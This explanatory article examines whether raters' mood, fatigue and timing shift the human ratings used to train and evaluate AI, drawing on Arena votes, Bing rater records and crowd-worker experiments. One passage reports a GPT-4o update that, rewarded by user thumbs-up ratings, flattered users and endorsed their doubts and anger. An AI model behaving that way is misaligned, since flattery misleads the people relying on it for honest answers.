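# Mood-driven drift in the human ratings used to train and evaluate AI

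## Human ratings in AI and the ways mood could move them

AI developers rely on human judgement both to train their models and to evaluate the finished ones. A person reads a chatbot's answers and records which of two is better, scores one out of seven, or just marks that they liked it. Mood-driven drift would be a change in these ratings over time caused by how the raters feel, not by a change in the answers. Few researchers have looked for it directly in AI ratings. The reasons for suspecting it come from how developers use the ratings, simple arithmetic, and studies of other kinds of judgement.

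### Where the judgements enter

Most training on human preferences starts from pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, and then adjust the chatbot to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Nathan Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", and keeps scores for single answers separately.

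Absolute ratings, which score single answers, matter more in evaluation. When OpenAI compared systems that summarise news articles, 15 trained raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed those scores and found that some raters were consistently lenient and others severe. After they adjusted for this, two systems trained on human feedback overtook all the other systems and the human-written summaries. They fitted the adjustment to each system separately, so the new order is less certain than the differences among raters.

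The best-known leaderboard, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), is based on public votes. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Developers can also use such votes to train models. In an October 2026 experiment reported in *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot and collected public votes on the results. They then gave each agent the votes on its own chatbot and three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten narrowed the gap to an NVIDIA reference model, after adjustment for answer length and formatting.

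The simplest rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from an ordinary user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that used these ratings as an additional reward signal. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout. The company's early view was that several changes together had weakened its main reward signal, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Mood was not part of that explanation, but the episode shows that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can help shape a widely used product.

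### From choices to scores

Both reward models and leaderboards usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two items' scores into the probability that a person prefers one of them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two items. Suppose a user stirred yeast into boiling water and asks why the bread did not rise. Answer A says curtly and correctly that boiling water kills yeast. Answer B is warm but mostly wrong, sympathising with the user, praising the attempt and blaming the flour. If A scores 4.8 and B scores 3.9, the difference is 0.9 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.407), or 0.71, so about 71 raters in 100 should pick A.

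In practice, the choices are known, and a computer searches for the scores that make them most probable. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Leaderboards stretch the scale to make it readable. On the one that Huang and colleagues use, a model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win 64% of the votes between them. The formula is an approximation and fits worst when the items are nearly identical. Across 1.8 million Arena votes, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry scores imply.

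### What goes into a single rating

An absolute rating has no second answer beside it, so more can get into the number. A simple way to write it is:

rating = item quality + rater leniency + time-dependent shift + random error

Item quality is the average score that a large and varied panel would give the answer under ordinary conditions. Rater leniency is how far one person's scores usually sit above or below the panel's. The time-dependent shift is how far that person's scores move from their usual level on a given day or in a given month. This is the term that mood would affect. Random error covers the rest, such as a misread sentence, a slip of the mouse, or a toss-up between 4 and 5. If the curt answer has a quality of 4.8, and a rater who usually scores 0.4 above the panel scores another 0.5 higher this afternoon but makes a random error of −0.7, the recorded score is 5.

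Statisticians who study examination marking have long had models for the other three terms. The many-facet Rasch model, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied to the summaries, estimates the quality of each piece of work and the severity of each rater together. It uses the odds of one score over the next one down, but the idea is the same as in the equation above. It has no term for time. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists among the usual assumptions that a rater's severity does not depend on the order in which the work arrives. Where that assumption fails, the effect of a rater's bad week may look like random error, or it may lower the estimated quality of the work read that week.

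### Mood, emotion and sentiment

A mood is a diffuse feeling that lasts hours or days and is not about the item being judged. An emotion is usually shorter and is about something specific, such as irritation at an evasive answer. Sentiment is optimism or pessimism that many people share at the same time. In finance, the word means only the part of that optimism or pessimism that is not justified by facts about an asset's value.

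The cause of a rater's feeling matters more here than the kind of feeling. Pleasure at a flattering answer is an integral feeling because the answer produced it, though it may be a poor guide to the answer's accuracy. Pleasure at the weather is an incidental feeling and carries no information about the answer. Raters may not keep the two apart. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, draw on the psychological account called feelings-as-information, in which people treat how they feel as a clue to how good something is. On this account, a cheerful rater would mistake part of their cheerfulness for approval of the answer.

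Some variation in ratings is noise rather than drift. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, use "noise" to mean unwanted variability in judgements, including when a doctor or judge decides the same matter differently in the morning and the afternoon, or on Monday and Wednesday. In The Conversation's interview *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, Kahneman explained that people can identify noise only in a set of judgements. Drift is a systematic change over time in how the same item is rated. It can be gradual or abrupt, like the sudden drop in scores from Microsoft Bing's search raters. One person's good and bad days, scattered over a month, are noise in the monthly average. They become drift if the bad days cluster or if many raters have them at once.

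### Level, weight and effort

Mood could alter ratings in more than one way, with quite different consequences. To illustrate, we can score the two bread answers separately for accuracy and warmth. The curt answer earns 6 for accuracy and 2 for warmth, and the warm answer earns 3 and 6. A rater who weights accuracy at 70% and warmth at 30% gives them the overall scores of 4.8 and 3.9 used above. The last column of the table treats the difference between the two overall scores as a Bradley–Terry difference.

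| Rater's condition | Curt answer | Warm answer | Chance of picking the curt answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 4.8 | 3.9 | 71% |
| Level shift: everything scores 0.5 higher | 5.3 | 4.4 | 71% |
| Weight shift: accuracy and warmth count equally | 4.0 | 4.5 | 38% |
| Effort shift: the rater guesses half the time | no steady score | no steady score | 61% |

A level shift raises or lowers all of a rater's scores by the same amount. If it raised the scores of a curt answer and a warm one, the rater would still prefer the same answer as before.

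In a weight shift, the rater comes to care more about one quality relative to another, which changes the answer they prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, and that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. Their examples concern differences between people and between contexts, so it is an inference that mood could push one person from the first reading of "helpful" to the second. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize more specifically that raters under prolonged strain would come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation, but they have no preference labels that confirm this.

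An effort shift is a change in how carefully the rater reads the answers. Someone who skims will miss that the flour was not to blame, and their choices will become more random. On a seven-point scale, the same carelessness might produce a string of safe 4s, which narrows the gap between the scores of good and bad answers. Effort can also rise, and a rater who starts checking every claim will find more faults in the same answers.

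### Why more raters do not always help

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to hire more of them, which works when their errors are independent. Suppose individual scores for the curt answer scatter around 4.8 with a typical error of 1 point. The typical error of the average is 1 point divided by the square root of the number of raters, so it falls to 0.2 with 25 raters, 0.1 with 100 and 0.01 with 10,000. The effect of raters' moods on the average shrinks in the same way if those moods are independent of one another.

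If every rater is 0.3 points more generous because of something they all experienced, averaging doesn't remove this shared shift. A hundred raters produce an average of roughly 5.1, give or take 0.1. With ten thousand raters, the margin narrows to 0.01, but the average is still 0.3 points too high.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through the same problem for pairwise choices. If 20% of labels come from raters in an altered state, and that state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, the overall preference for it rises by 0.20 × 15, or 3 points. An even split becomes 53 to 47, whatever the size of the dataset.

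A milder problem arises when raters who work together have correlated errors that still cancel in the long run. A standard survey formula accounts for this by dividing the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike its members' answers are. With groups of 200 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. Adding more groups would help, but enlarging them barely would, since at that ρ no group can carry more information than ten independent people. These values are illustrative, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say, because nobody has directly measured ρ among the people who label preferences for AI training.

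The one relevant measurement from public votes comes from Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), who studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. When they allowed for votes in the same week moving together, the standard error of their main estimate rose from 0.07 to 0.18. So something pushes many voters the same way in the same week. It could be the news, a temporary fault on the site or a shared mood, and the vote log doesn't show which.

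### Other causes of the same pattern

Chen and colleagues' main finding is that the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024, against an average of 17.1%. This is clearly drift, but mood probably didn't cause it. A mood that lasts hours or days cannot produce a fifteen-month rise. A lasting public sentiment about AI might, but there are several more ordinary explanations to consider first.

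Turnover among raters can also move average scores. If enthusiasts leave and sceptics arrive, the average falls although no individual has changed. Comparing each rater with their own past ratings avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues did so for 24,508 voter identifiers seen over at least a month and still found a rise of 1.90 points a month. The pool had changed as well, since people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The identifiers come from network addresses, so some may cover a whole household or office. Many datasets do not allow even this imperfect comparison. For example, the Arena data in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) do not identify voters.

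New instructions, a new page layout or a harder set of questions can shift every rater's judgments overnight, so their effects are easy to confuse with those of a shared mood. On Arena, the rise remained after controls for the recorded features of the prompts, at 1.57 points a month, and it continued within the periods between changes to the voting page. Paid labelling is harder to check from outside. According to Lambert, the detailed instructions that a laboratory agrees with its labelling contractor normally stay private, so an outsider who sees a jump in the labels can't tell whether the instructions changed at the same time.

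Fatigue is the factor most similar to mood, and the two often occur together. Fatigue builds up with time on the task and eases after rest, whereas a low mood can be present from the first item of the day. If scores change with the time of day, either could be the cause, so a study needs to record both hours worked and how the rater feels. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) separates the two, but only in a simulation. It assumes that each point of mood on a ten-point scale changes an annotator's performance by 6%, a figure adapted from research on workplace productivity, so it offers no evidence about real annotators.

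Finally, a rater may change their mind. Someone who has learned that confident answers often contain invented facts will rightly mark them down. The rater can give a reason for such a change, and it tends to last, while a mood effect should fade with the mood. The Arena voters may have changed their minds in this way. As better models arrived, an answer that passed for good in 2023 may no longer have seemed good enough. But it isn't clear from the votes whether people raised their standard or began to read more closely, and Chen and colleagues leave that open.

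## Microsoft Bing's search raters: scores that change with the hour and the day

Some of the most detailed published figures on how raters' scores change with time come from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft pays outside workers to score the web pages that Bing returns, and its engineers compare the average scores to decide whether a new version of the ranking software is better than the old one. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) used records of this work to examine whether scores varied with the hour, the day and the length of a working session. The raters scored web pages, so any conclusion about preference labels for chatbots is an inference.

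### A sudden drop in April 2021

Every day, Microsoft used tens of thousands of labels to recalculate a quality score for one part of the search engine. The score normally moved by about 0.1 points from day to day, but in April 2021 it fell by almost 1.5 points nearly overnight. The scale has 100 points according to the paper's text but runs from −100 to +100 in its graph. The fall was small on either scale, but it was about fifteen times the usual daily change.

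The engineers traced the fall to labels collected over a few days, especially those from raters in a small number of countries. The rating system and the workload had not changed, and the engineers knew of no change to the ranking software that could explain the fall. When they collected more labels, the score went back to normal. The search results had probably not gotten worse, but a team testing a new feature that week could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the feature.

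The scores fell just as a major religious festival began, and the biggest changes were mostly in countries where many people observe it. Thomas and colleagues, who don't name the festival, suggest that fasting, ceremonies and disrupted routines may have left some raters tired or hungry. They couldn't interview the raters, though, and they call their explanation impossible to prove.

A change in who was working could have had the same effect. Bing's raters differ widely in how generously they score. In one of the paper's models, their usual scores ran from 7 to 79 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the middle half of raters spanned 13 points. If some raters took the festival off, and 12% of the labels moved from raters at the top of that middle half to raters at the bottom, the average label would fall by about 1.6 points with no change in anyone's mood.

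Low mood is a less obvious explanation, because holidays tend to cheer people up. In *Weekends and Subjective Well-Being*, Helliwell and Wang (2011) used a daily poll of Americans and found more happiness and laughter, and less worry and sadness, at weekends and on public holidays. If the festival had the same effect, and cheerful raters are generous, Bing's scores should have risen, but they fell. Low mood is still possible, since a period of fasting may feel quite unlike an American public holiday, but hunger or lost sleep fits the drop at least as well.

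### Scores by hour and by weekday

The daily and weekly patterns repeat, so they are better evidence than the April drop, which happened once. To study them, the researchers took several hundred thousand labels from one long-running task, in which raters called each page bad, fair, good, excellent or perfect. They converted these labels to scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Each hour of the day had around 10,000 scores from more than 100 raters, and the whole set covered almost 20 combinations of language and region.

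Scores were lowest between 2am and 6am in the rater's local time and highest in the morning and early afternoon. They averaged 3.79 points below the overall average in the lowest hour and 2.71 points above it in the highest, a range of 6.5 points. Moving about one page in four up a category would change the average by the same amount.

A simple average could produce this pattern even if no rater ever changed. If severe raters preferred working at night, night scores would be low. The researchers therefore fitted a mixed-effects model, which works much like the earlier equation for a single rating, with the hour of the day as the time-dependent shift. The model estimates each rater's usual level along with the effects of the hours, so it attributes low scores to the hour only when they are low by that rater's own standard. The differences between hours remained, and the strongest was 5.5 standard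 errors from zero, far too large to attribute to chance.

The model has no term for the page being rated, so it compares the average scores of different pages at different hours. The software shuffled pages only among those available at the time. If Microsoft tended to release harder searches overnight, night scores would fall even if the raters' judgment stayed the same. The authors reduced this risk by using only pages returned by production-quality ranking software, but they did not compare ratings of the same page at different hours. Drift is therefore a plausible inference rather than a direct observation.

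The weekly pattern was smaller, from 1.02 points below average to 1.22 above, with about 50,000 scores for each day. Across all regions, raters gave higher scores early in the week than late in the week, but individual countries differed a good deal from this pattern. Scores rose sharply at the weekend in the United States, with a much smaller weekend rise in China, and raters in Spain gave very low scores on Mondays. Correcting every country's scores with one global weekday adjustment would therefore make some of them worse.

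These raters had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test. Microsoft audited them and paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush. The researchers expect larger swings among less trained workers, which is reasonable, but they have no comparison group to confirm it.

### What happens during a working session

Scores also rose within a session, by 1.09 points an hour. A session was a run of labels by one rater with no break of more than an hour. As a session went on, consecutive scores grew more alike, and each label took on average 0.16 seconds less than the one before.

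Thomas and colleagues interpret this as fatigue. Raters had to check several things about each page, including the expertise behind it and whether it suited the searcher's location, and a tired rater may find it easier to assume the page is adequate. This would be an effort shift, in the terms used earlier, that also raises the average. Practice could make raters faster too, but practice alone would not obviously make their scores converge on "good". Thomas and colleagues also mention that the layout may have made the buttons for good scores easier to click. They did not test whether the later labels were less accurate, which would be the most direct sign of fatigue.

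The session effect was strongest around 8am and 5pm, at either end of the working day, and reversed at night, when scores fell the longer people worked. The paper reports these interactions as multiples, such as 23 times at 8am and −16 times at 10pm, but does not state the baseline, so the directions are easier to interpret than the sizes.

Ratings also shifted within a session for reasons other than tiredness. When a rater's first label was "bad", later labels in that session were 9% more likely to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". This effect faded after about ten pages. Pages also scored higher when the rater had already seen their website. Each earlier page from the same site added half a point, so the fifth scored about 2 points above the first. Raters who worked on more kinds of task in a day agreed slightly less often with the known correct answers, by 0.3% per task.

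If a rater's mood lowered the first label of a session, that label might in turn lower the next few. Nobody has tested this, and the first label may depend on which page came up first rather than on the rater's mood.

### Was it mood?

The authors propose mood as one possible explanation of the daily swing, but they did not measure it. They cite a study that counted smiles, which were more common by day and much rarer among people awake overnight. They also cite *Diurnal and Seasonal Mood Vary with Work, Sleep, and Daylength*, in which Golder and Macy (2011) counted emotional words in 509 million Twitter messages from about 2.4 million people and compared each person with their own average.

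The mood pattern on Twitter only partly matches Bing's scores. Negative words were rarest in the morning and most common at night, which fits Bing's higher scores in the morning and lower scores at night. But positive words peaked early in the morning and near midnight, and fell from mid-morning as the working day began, while Bing's scores were still almost 2 points above average at 2pm. People who were most active late at night had a quite different rhythm from everyone else, and they may be over-represented among those who label web pages at 4am.

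Surveys disagree about when people feel best. In *Will things feel better in the morning?*, Bu, Bone and Fancourt (2025) analysed about 900,000 responses from 49,218 adults in England and found that people generally felt best in the morning and worst around midnight, though the differences were at most 15% of a standard deviation. They excluded responses between midnight and 6am because there were so few, and Bing's scores were lowest during most of those hours. In *Soccer results affect subjective well-being, but only briefly*, a smartphone study during the 2014 World Cup, well-being rose weakly through the day and was highest towards midnight.

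The weekday evidence is also mixed. American raters were more generous at weekends, which fits Helliwell and Wang's finding that people were happier then. But Bing's raters as a whole were more generous early in the week, even though Golder and Macy's worldwide sample also showed more positive words at weekends. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ordinary*, which the Bing paper cites, found a weekly cycle in how often people in 46 countries reported having a good day. A weekly mood effect is therefore possible in principle, and could differ between countries, but this finding does not show that raters' moods followed the same cycle as their scores.

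Fatigue from work explains the rise in scores within daytime sessions but not the low scores at night, since tired daytime raters gave higher scores. Lost sleep may explain the night scores better, because a person who should be asleep may lose patience with a mediocre page or miss what is good about it. Lost sleep can also worsen mood, so evidence that it affected scores would not rule out an effect of mood. Time of day alone can't separate the two, because tiredness and mood both change over the day. In *Emotional experience in the mornings and the evenings*, people reported less positive emotion in the evening than in the morning, but the estimated rise in fatigue was several times larger (0.65 against 0.14).

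There is less evidence for hunger as an explanation outside the festival. Hunger should lower scores towards the end of the morning, but the paper describes high scores in the morning and early afternoon. There is more evidence for routine. At weekends, the late-night drop in scores was smaller, while scores in the late afternoon and early evening were lower. A purely biological rhythm should look much the same on Saturday as on Tuesday, so something about how people arrange their days must matter too. It could be later bedtimes, different working hours, or the pleasure of a day off.

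Other measurements from the same raters could help separate mood from effort. If people at 4am used the full range of scores, worked at their usual speed and agreed with the known answers as often as usual, but marked everything a little lower, that would look like a level shift, and mood would be a plausible cause. Rushed and less accurate labels would suggest lower effort. The paper reports speed and spread over the course of a session but not by hour of the day. It would be even better to ask the raters how they felt, as researchers have done with other crowd workers.

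### How equal systems get unequal scores

The cause matters less for the most practical consequence, which is that the time of rating can decide which system wins. When raters score two systems at different times, the recorded gap is:

recorded gap = true gap + (shift when rating the new system − shift when rating the old one)

Suppose two versions of a search engine are equally good, with a true average score of 60. Raters score the old one at the hour when raters in the Bing data were harshest, and the new one at the hour when they were most generous.

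| | True quality | Shift at that hour | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60 | −3.79 | 56.2 |
| New version | 60 | +2.71 | 62.7 |

The new version appears to win by 6.5 points. According to Thomas and colleagues, real versions usually differ by a few points at most, so the error would be larger than most true improvements. As with any shared shift, collecting more labels would not remove the error and would only make the false difference look more statistically significant.

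This can happen without anyone planning it, because a team usually scores its existing system first and the challenger later. The two systems often return many of the same pages, and the team reuses the old labels for those. If 70% of the challenger's pages already have labels from the harsh hour and raters score the other 30% in the generous hour, the false advantage is 30% of 6.5, or about 2 points. This smaller error is more dangerous in practice than the full 6.5 points, because a 2-point gain looks like a normal success.

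The same thing can happen with AI models over months. Suppose a company has raters score model A's answers in January and model B's in July, on a scale from 1 to 7. A is slightly better, with a true average of 5.2 against 5.0, but by July the raters have become 0.3 points more generous. B scores 5.3 and appears better than A. The order reverses whenever the change in the raters favours the worse model by more than the true gap.

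Slower changes are probably a bigger danger here than the hour of the day. A large rating job runs round the clock, so its good and bad hours partly cancel out, but slower changes don't. The company may have hired different people or rewritten its instructions, or the raters may have come to expect more, as Arena's voters perhaps did. Average mood could also contribute. Bu and colleagues found that all their measures of mental health and well-being were best in summer, so a model rated in July might get slightly higher ratings than one rated in January. The step from well-being to ratings is a guess, and the 0.3 is an illustrative figure.

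To prevent the problem, Thomas and colleagues recommend releasing the rating jobs for all systems at the same time. Raters in different countries will still work at different local hours, but each system gets the same mixture of hours. They also advise having raters score some items in more than one batch to reveal any change. Rating older output alongside new output is easier for a chatbot than for a search engine. A company can store model A's January answers and mix them, unlabelled, with model B's in July, whereas a web page may have changed or vanished.

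Showing both answers side by side also removes a level shift, as the bread example showed, but it introduces other errors. Bing's experienced raters favoured the left-hand page of results by about 2%. In a test with 1,000 untrained raters, 21% preferred a page with a jarring neon-green background when it was on the right, and 32% preferred it when it was on the left. The paper therefore advises showing each system equally often on each side.

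### From human raters to language models

Microsoft has since handed much of this work to a language model. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) reports that Bing had used such models, together with expert human labellers, for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. The labels were tested against about 2.5 million pairs of results for which real searchers had indicated the better one. GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than Bing's typical crowd workers and cost a twentieth as much. Microsoft's own employees were 24% more accurate than the crowd workers. In a December 2023 conference talk, *Using Language Models for Relevance Labelling*, Thomas described the system as GPT-4 working "at web scale" under human oversight.

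A language model does not get tired, but its labels can still change when its instructions are reworded. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues rewrote one set of instructions in 42 ways that meant much the same thing. Agreement with human experts ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A small edit to the instructions could therefore cause as abrupt a jump as the one in April 2021. To guard against this, Microsoft relabels a fixed set of searches, whose labels should not change from day to day, and has trained people recheck a sample of labels every week. Large disagreements between the model and these people are rare, and investigators side with each about equally often.

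Chatbots' scores seem to depend less on the passage of time than on the material around an item. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compared chatbots' scores for the same political actions over several weeks. The typical difference between two scores grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points as the interval lengthened from one day to 25. It grew more between scores given on the same day and scores given a day apart, most likely because the order of the items changed overnight. On the same day, some chatbots' scores differed from one another by 0.67 to 0.88 points.

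Replacing human raters with a model partway through a series of tests also shifts the scores. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) found that an automatic labelling tool could replace human labels when measuring how well search systems performed, but that the human assessors were stricter. Scores given by people last year would therefore not be directly comparable with scores given by the tool to a similar system this year. *JudgeBlender* (Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2025) adds that relying on a single model can favour search systems built on similar models, an error that would persist even if raters and tool worked on the same day.

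No later rating programme of this size appears to have published its scores by hour and weekday. The closest is the Arena vote log, but the average quality of Arena's models rose almost steadily over time. Chen and colleagues therefore could not separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew over the same period. They suggest asking the same panel to rate the same set of answers at intervals. A laboratory could also repeat the hourly part of the Bing analysis on its own preference data if it kept each label's time and the rater's time zone and anonymous ID.

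## Crowd workers who reported their mood before working

Bing's records show when its raters worked but not how they felt. A few researchers have asked crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, about their mood. In *Just the right mood for HIT!*, Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon (2020) had 600 workers report their mood and then do tasks with known correct answers. Their main finding is that workers in pleasant moods produced work of over 20% higher quality, but the results for individual tasks are less impressive.

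### Mood and accuracy on four tasks

Each worker first reported their mood by choosing one of nine pictures. Four stood for pleasant moods (cheerful, excited, relaxed or calm), four for unpleasant ones (tense, irritated, sad or bored), and one was neutral. About 74% of workers chose a pleasant mood and 23% an unpleasant one. The researchers left the remaining 3% out of their comparisons. Each worker then did five required items of a single task and could do up to 45 more for a small bonus.

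The researchers ran each task on an ordinary web page and through two chatbots, one brisk and enthusiastic, the other calm and polite. The brisk one warned workers that they had to finish within 30 minutes to get paid, while the polite one told them 30 minutes should be plenty. There were twelve combinations of four tasks and three interfaces, each with a group of 50 workers.

| Task | What the worker did | Accuracy in pleasant and unpleasant moods |
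|---|---|---|
| Information finding | Looked up a shop's star rating on Google Maps | Brisk chatbot: 68.2% against 46.3%. Polite chatbot: 63.3% against 43.1%. Web page: no significant gap reported |
| Sentiment labelling | Judged the overall sentiment of shop reviews | No significant gap reported |
| CAPTCHA recognition | Typed the letters shown in an image | No significant gap reported |
| Image classification | Named the animal in a picture | No significant gap reported |

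The "over 20%" figure is therefore a gap of 20 to 22 percentage points, found on one task with two of its three interfaces. Of the four tasks, sentiment labelling is the most similar to AI preference work, because the worker reads a text and judges it. Mood made no detectable difference to accuracy on that task. The study could have missed a moderate difference, though, because a typical group of 50 had only about 11 people in unpleasant moods. With so few, even the 22-point gap could reflect a true difference of anywhere from a few points to about 40.

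The two significant gaps could also be luck. If mood had no effect, each comparison would still have a 5% chance of looking significant, and twelve comparisons would produce two or more such results about 12% of the time. But both gaps are on the same task and in the same direction. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier study of crowd workers' moods and their reactions to rejected work, which also found that people in pleasant moods did significantly better at finding information. However, *In What Mood Are You Today?* (Zhuang and Gadiraju, 2019), which used information-finding tasks too, found that mood affected how engaged workers felt but did not find the same effect on their performance.

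The interface seems to have mattered at least as much as mood. When finding information, workers in unpleasant moods averaged 76.1% with the web page but 43.1% with the polite chatbot. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people in a bad mood may not want a conversation. If so, mood could affect ratings more when raters chat with a model before judging it, as Arena's visitors do, than when they read finished answers. Nobody has tested this on preference labels.

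### Accuracy and generosity

Accuracy does not show whether cheerful raters are more generous. A worker who calls every mixed review positive could be as accurate as one who calls every mixed review negative. To detect a difference in generosity, a researcher would have to check whether errors made in pleasant moods lean towards "positive". Qiu and colleagues counted only right and wrong answers, but they released the workers' responses, so someone could do this check without a new experiment.

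Their study does include some absolute ratings, because workers filled in a questionnaire about the task afterwards. Workers who used the brisk chatbot to classify images rated their engagement at 5.1 out of 7 if they started in a pleasant mood and 3.8 if they started in an unpleasant one. This is the statistically strongest mood result described here, since a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 10,000 times. With the same chatbot, the gaps were smaller for information finding (4.4 against 3.7) and CAPTCHAs (4.4 against 3.4).

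Sentiment labelling with the polite chatbot showed a similar pattern. Workers in unpleasant moods rated the workload at 54.9 out of 100, against 43.3 for those in pleasant moods. But they also did more optional items, 10.8 on average against 7.2. Outside paid labelling, *Revealing the role of user moods in struggling search tasks* (2019) found that people in unpleasant moods perceived difficult web searches as harder.

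These results could mean that a bad mood lowers all of a person's scores. But the workers were rating their own experience, and the task may really have been duller or more tiring for someone who arrived irritated, in which case the lower rating was accurate. A rater who scores a chatbot's answer is supposed to assess the answer rather than their own experience, and none of these studies measured whether mood affects that kind of score.

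### Reported moods and assigned moods

The workers in these studies reported whatever mood they were in, so those in pleasant and unpleasant moods may have differed in other ways. Carelessness alone could produce a gap in accuracy between the two groups. A worker who picks one of the nine pictures at random has a 44% chance of choosing an unpleasant mood, about twice the share of the whole sample who chose one, so workers who pick at random would be over-represented in the unpleasant group.

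Suppose 10% of workers click at random and then get every item wrong, while the rest average 70% whatever their mood. Random clickers would make up about 20% of the unpleasant group and 6% of the pleasant group. The groups would average 56% and 66%, a gap of almost 10 points even though mood had no effect. The 10% is illustrative and probably too high, since Qiu and colleagues admitted only workers with approval rates above 95%. Carelessness cannot easily explain why workers in unpleasant moods did well on the web page. But money worries, poor health or a noisy home could each worsen both mood and accuracy, and mood reports alone cannot separate the effects of these problems from the effect of mood.

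Randomly assigning workers to moods solves this problem, and it can reverse the conclusion. *Affect and Creative Performance on Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Morris, Dontcheva and colleagues, 2013) describes three experiments on creative tasks in which workers who were primed to feel happy did better, while workers who reported already feeling happy did worse. An employer who read only the second result might avoid happy workers, even though improving workers' moods would have helped.

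The researchers discuss their results in light of earlier work on mood salience, which is how aware people are of their own mood. Beginning a study with a mood question draws attention to the mood and might change its influence. A study could check for this by asking half the raters about their mood before they work and the other half afterwards.

Where assignment is impractical, researchers can use events that change people's moods but are otherwise unrelated to their work. Coviello, Deserranno and colleagues (2022) did this with 2,720 workers in nine American call centres in *Effect of mood and worker incentives on workplace productivity*. When workers logged in to a staff website, they were asked whether they felt frustrated, exhausted, so-so, good or unstoppable, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 5. Rain outside one call centre did not change how many people rang, because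 callers anywhere in the country reached whichever worker was free.

Rain lowered workers' mood scores by 0.037 points and raised the number of calls they handled by 0.049 an hour. If rain affected calls only through mood, each one-point improvement in mood would reduce calls by 0.049 / 0.037, or about 1.3 an hour. A local baseball team's win the day before gave a similar estimate of 0.9 fewer calls an hour. Combining both kinds of event gave an estimate of 1.1 fewer, compared with an average of 7.1 calls. The agreement matters because rain might distract workers in some way unrelated to mood, and a baseball result would not distract them in the same way.

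A simple comparison of each worker's good and bad days suggested a much smaller effect, 0.07 fewer calls for each one-point rise in mood. Coviello and colleagues think this is partly because a productive day also improves a worker's mood, which hides some of the loss. Better moods went with higher productivity when workers said that something at work had caused their mood, but the two were unrelated when workers named something outside work.

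The large estimates also need some caution because they describe a one-point change in mood, and rain changed mood by less than a twenty-fifth of a point. On a rainy day, the average worker handled under 1% more calls. Better mood had no detectable effect on the length of calls or on customers' satisfaction, but workers in better moods spent more time off the phone.

The result also depended on pay: the loss was largest among workers on fixed pay and smaller among those who earned commission, and a better mood may have helped workers whose pay was mostly variable. A good mood might therefore make Mechanical Turk workers, who are paid per item, work harder and Bing's raters, who are paid by the hour, take longer breaks, although neither change would show how generously they score.

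### Carry-over from the previous item

Some changes in a rater's labels come from the previous item and are easy to confuse with the effects of mood. In *Unintentional affective priming during labeling may bias labels*, Shen, Lapedriza and Picard (2019) had crowd workers label computer-generated faces on a seven-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. In one experiment, some workers saw a neutral face after two to four happy faces, while others saw the same neutral face after sad or angry ones.

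Depending on the length of the run, 50% to 58% of the neutral faces received a higher average label after happy faces, which is carry-over, and 31% to 43% received a lower one, which is contrast (a neutral face looks sadder by comparison with happy ones). With only about ten labels for each version, the difference was not statistically significant for any single face. But some faces showed contrast at all three run lengths, so the direction of the effect may depend on the item.

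Each label also correlated with the one before it, at between 0.06 and 0.13. These correlations could arise without carry-over from one face to the next, because a generous rater gives high labels throughout. A rater in a good mood for the whole session could produce the same pattern. Shen and colleagues asked workers about their mood before each set of faces but did not report whether the answers predicted the labels.

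Shuffling the items does not necessarily remove carry-over. Across ten shuffled orders, the correlation between a neutral face's label and the run of happy or unhappy faces before it ranged from −0.19 to 0.33, and was significant in four. Averaging the ratings should cancel most of this error if each rater gets a different order, but the error remains if every rater sees the same order, because each item then always follows the same items. Shen and colleagues recommend using several orders, with more than one annotator on each.

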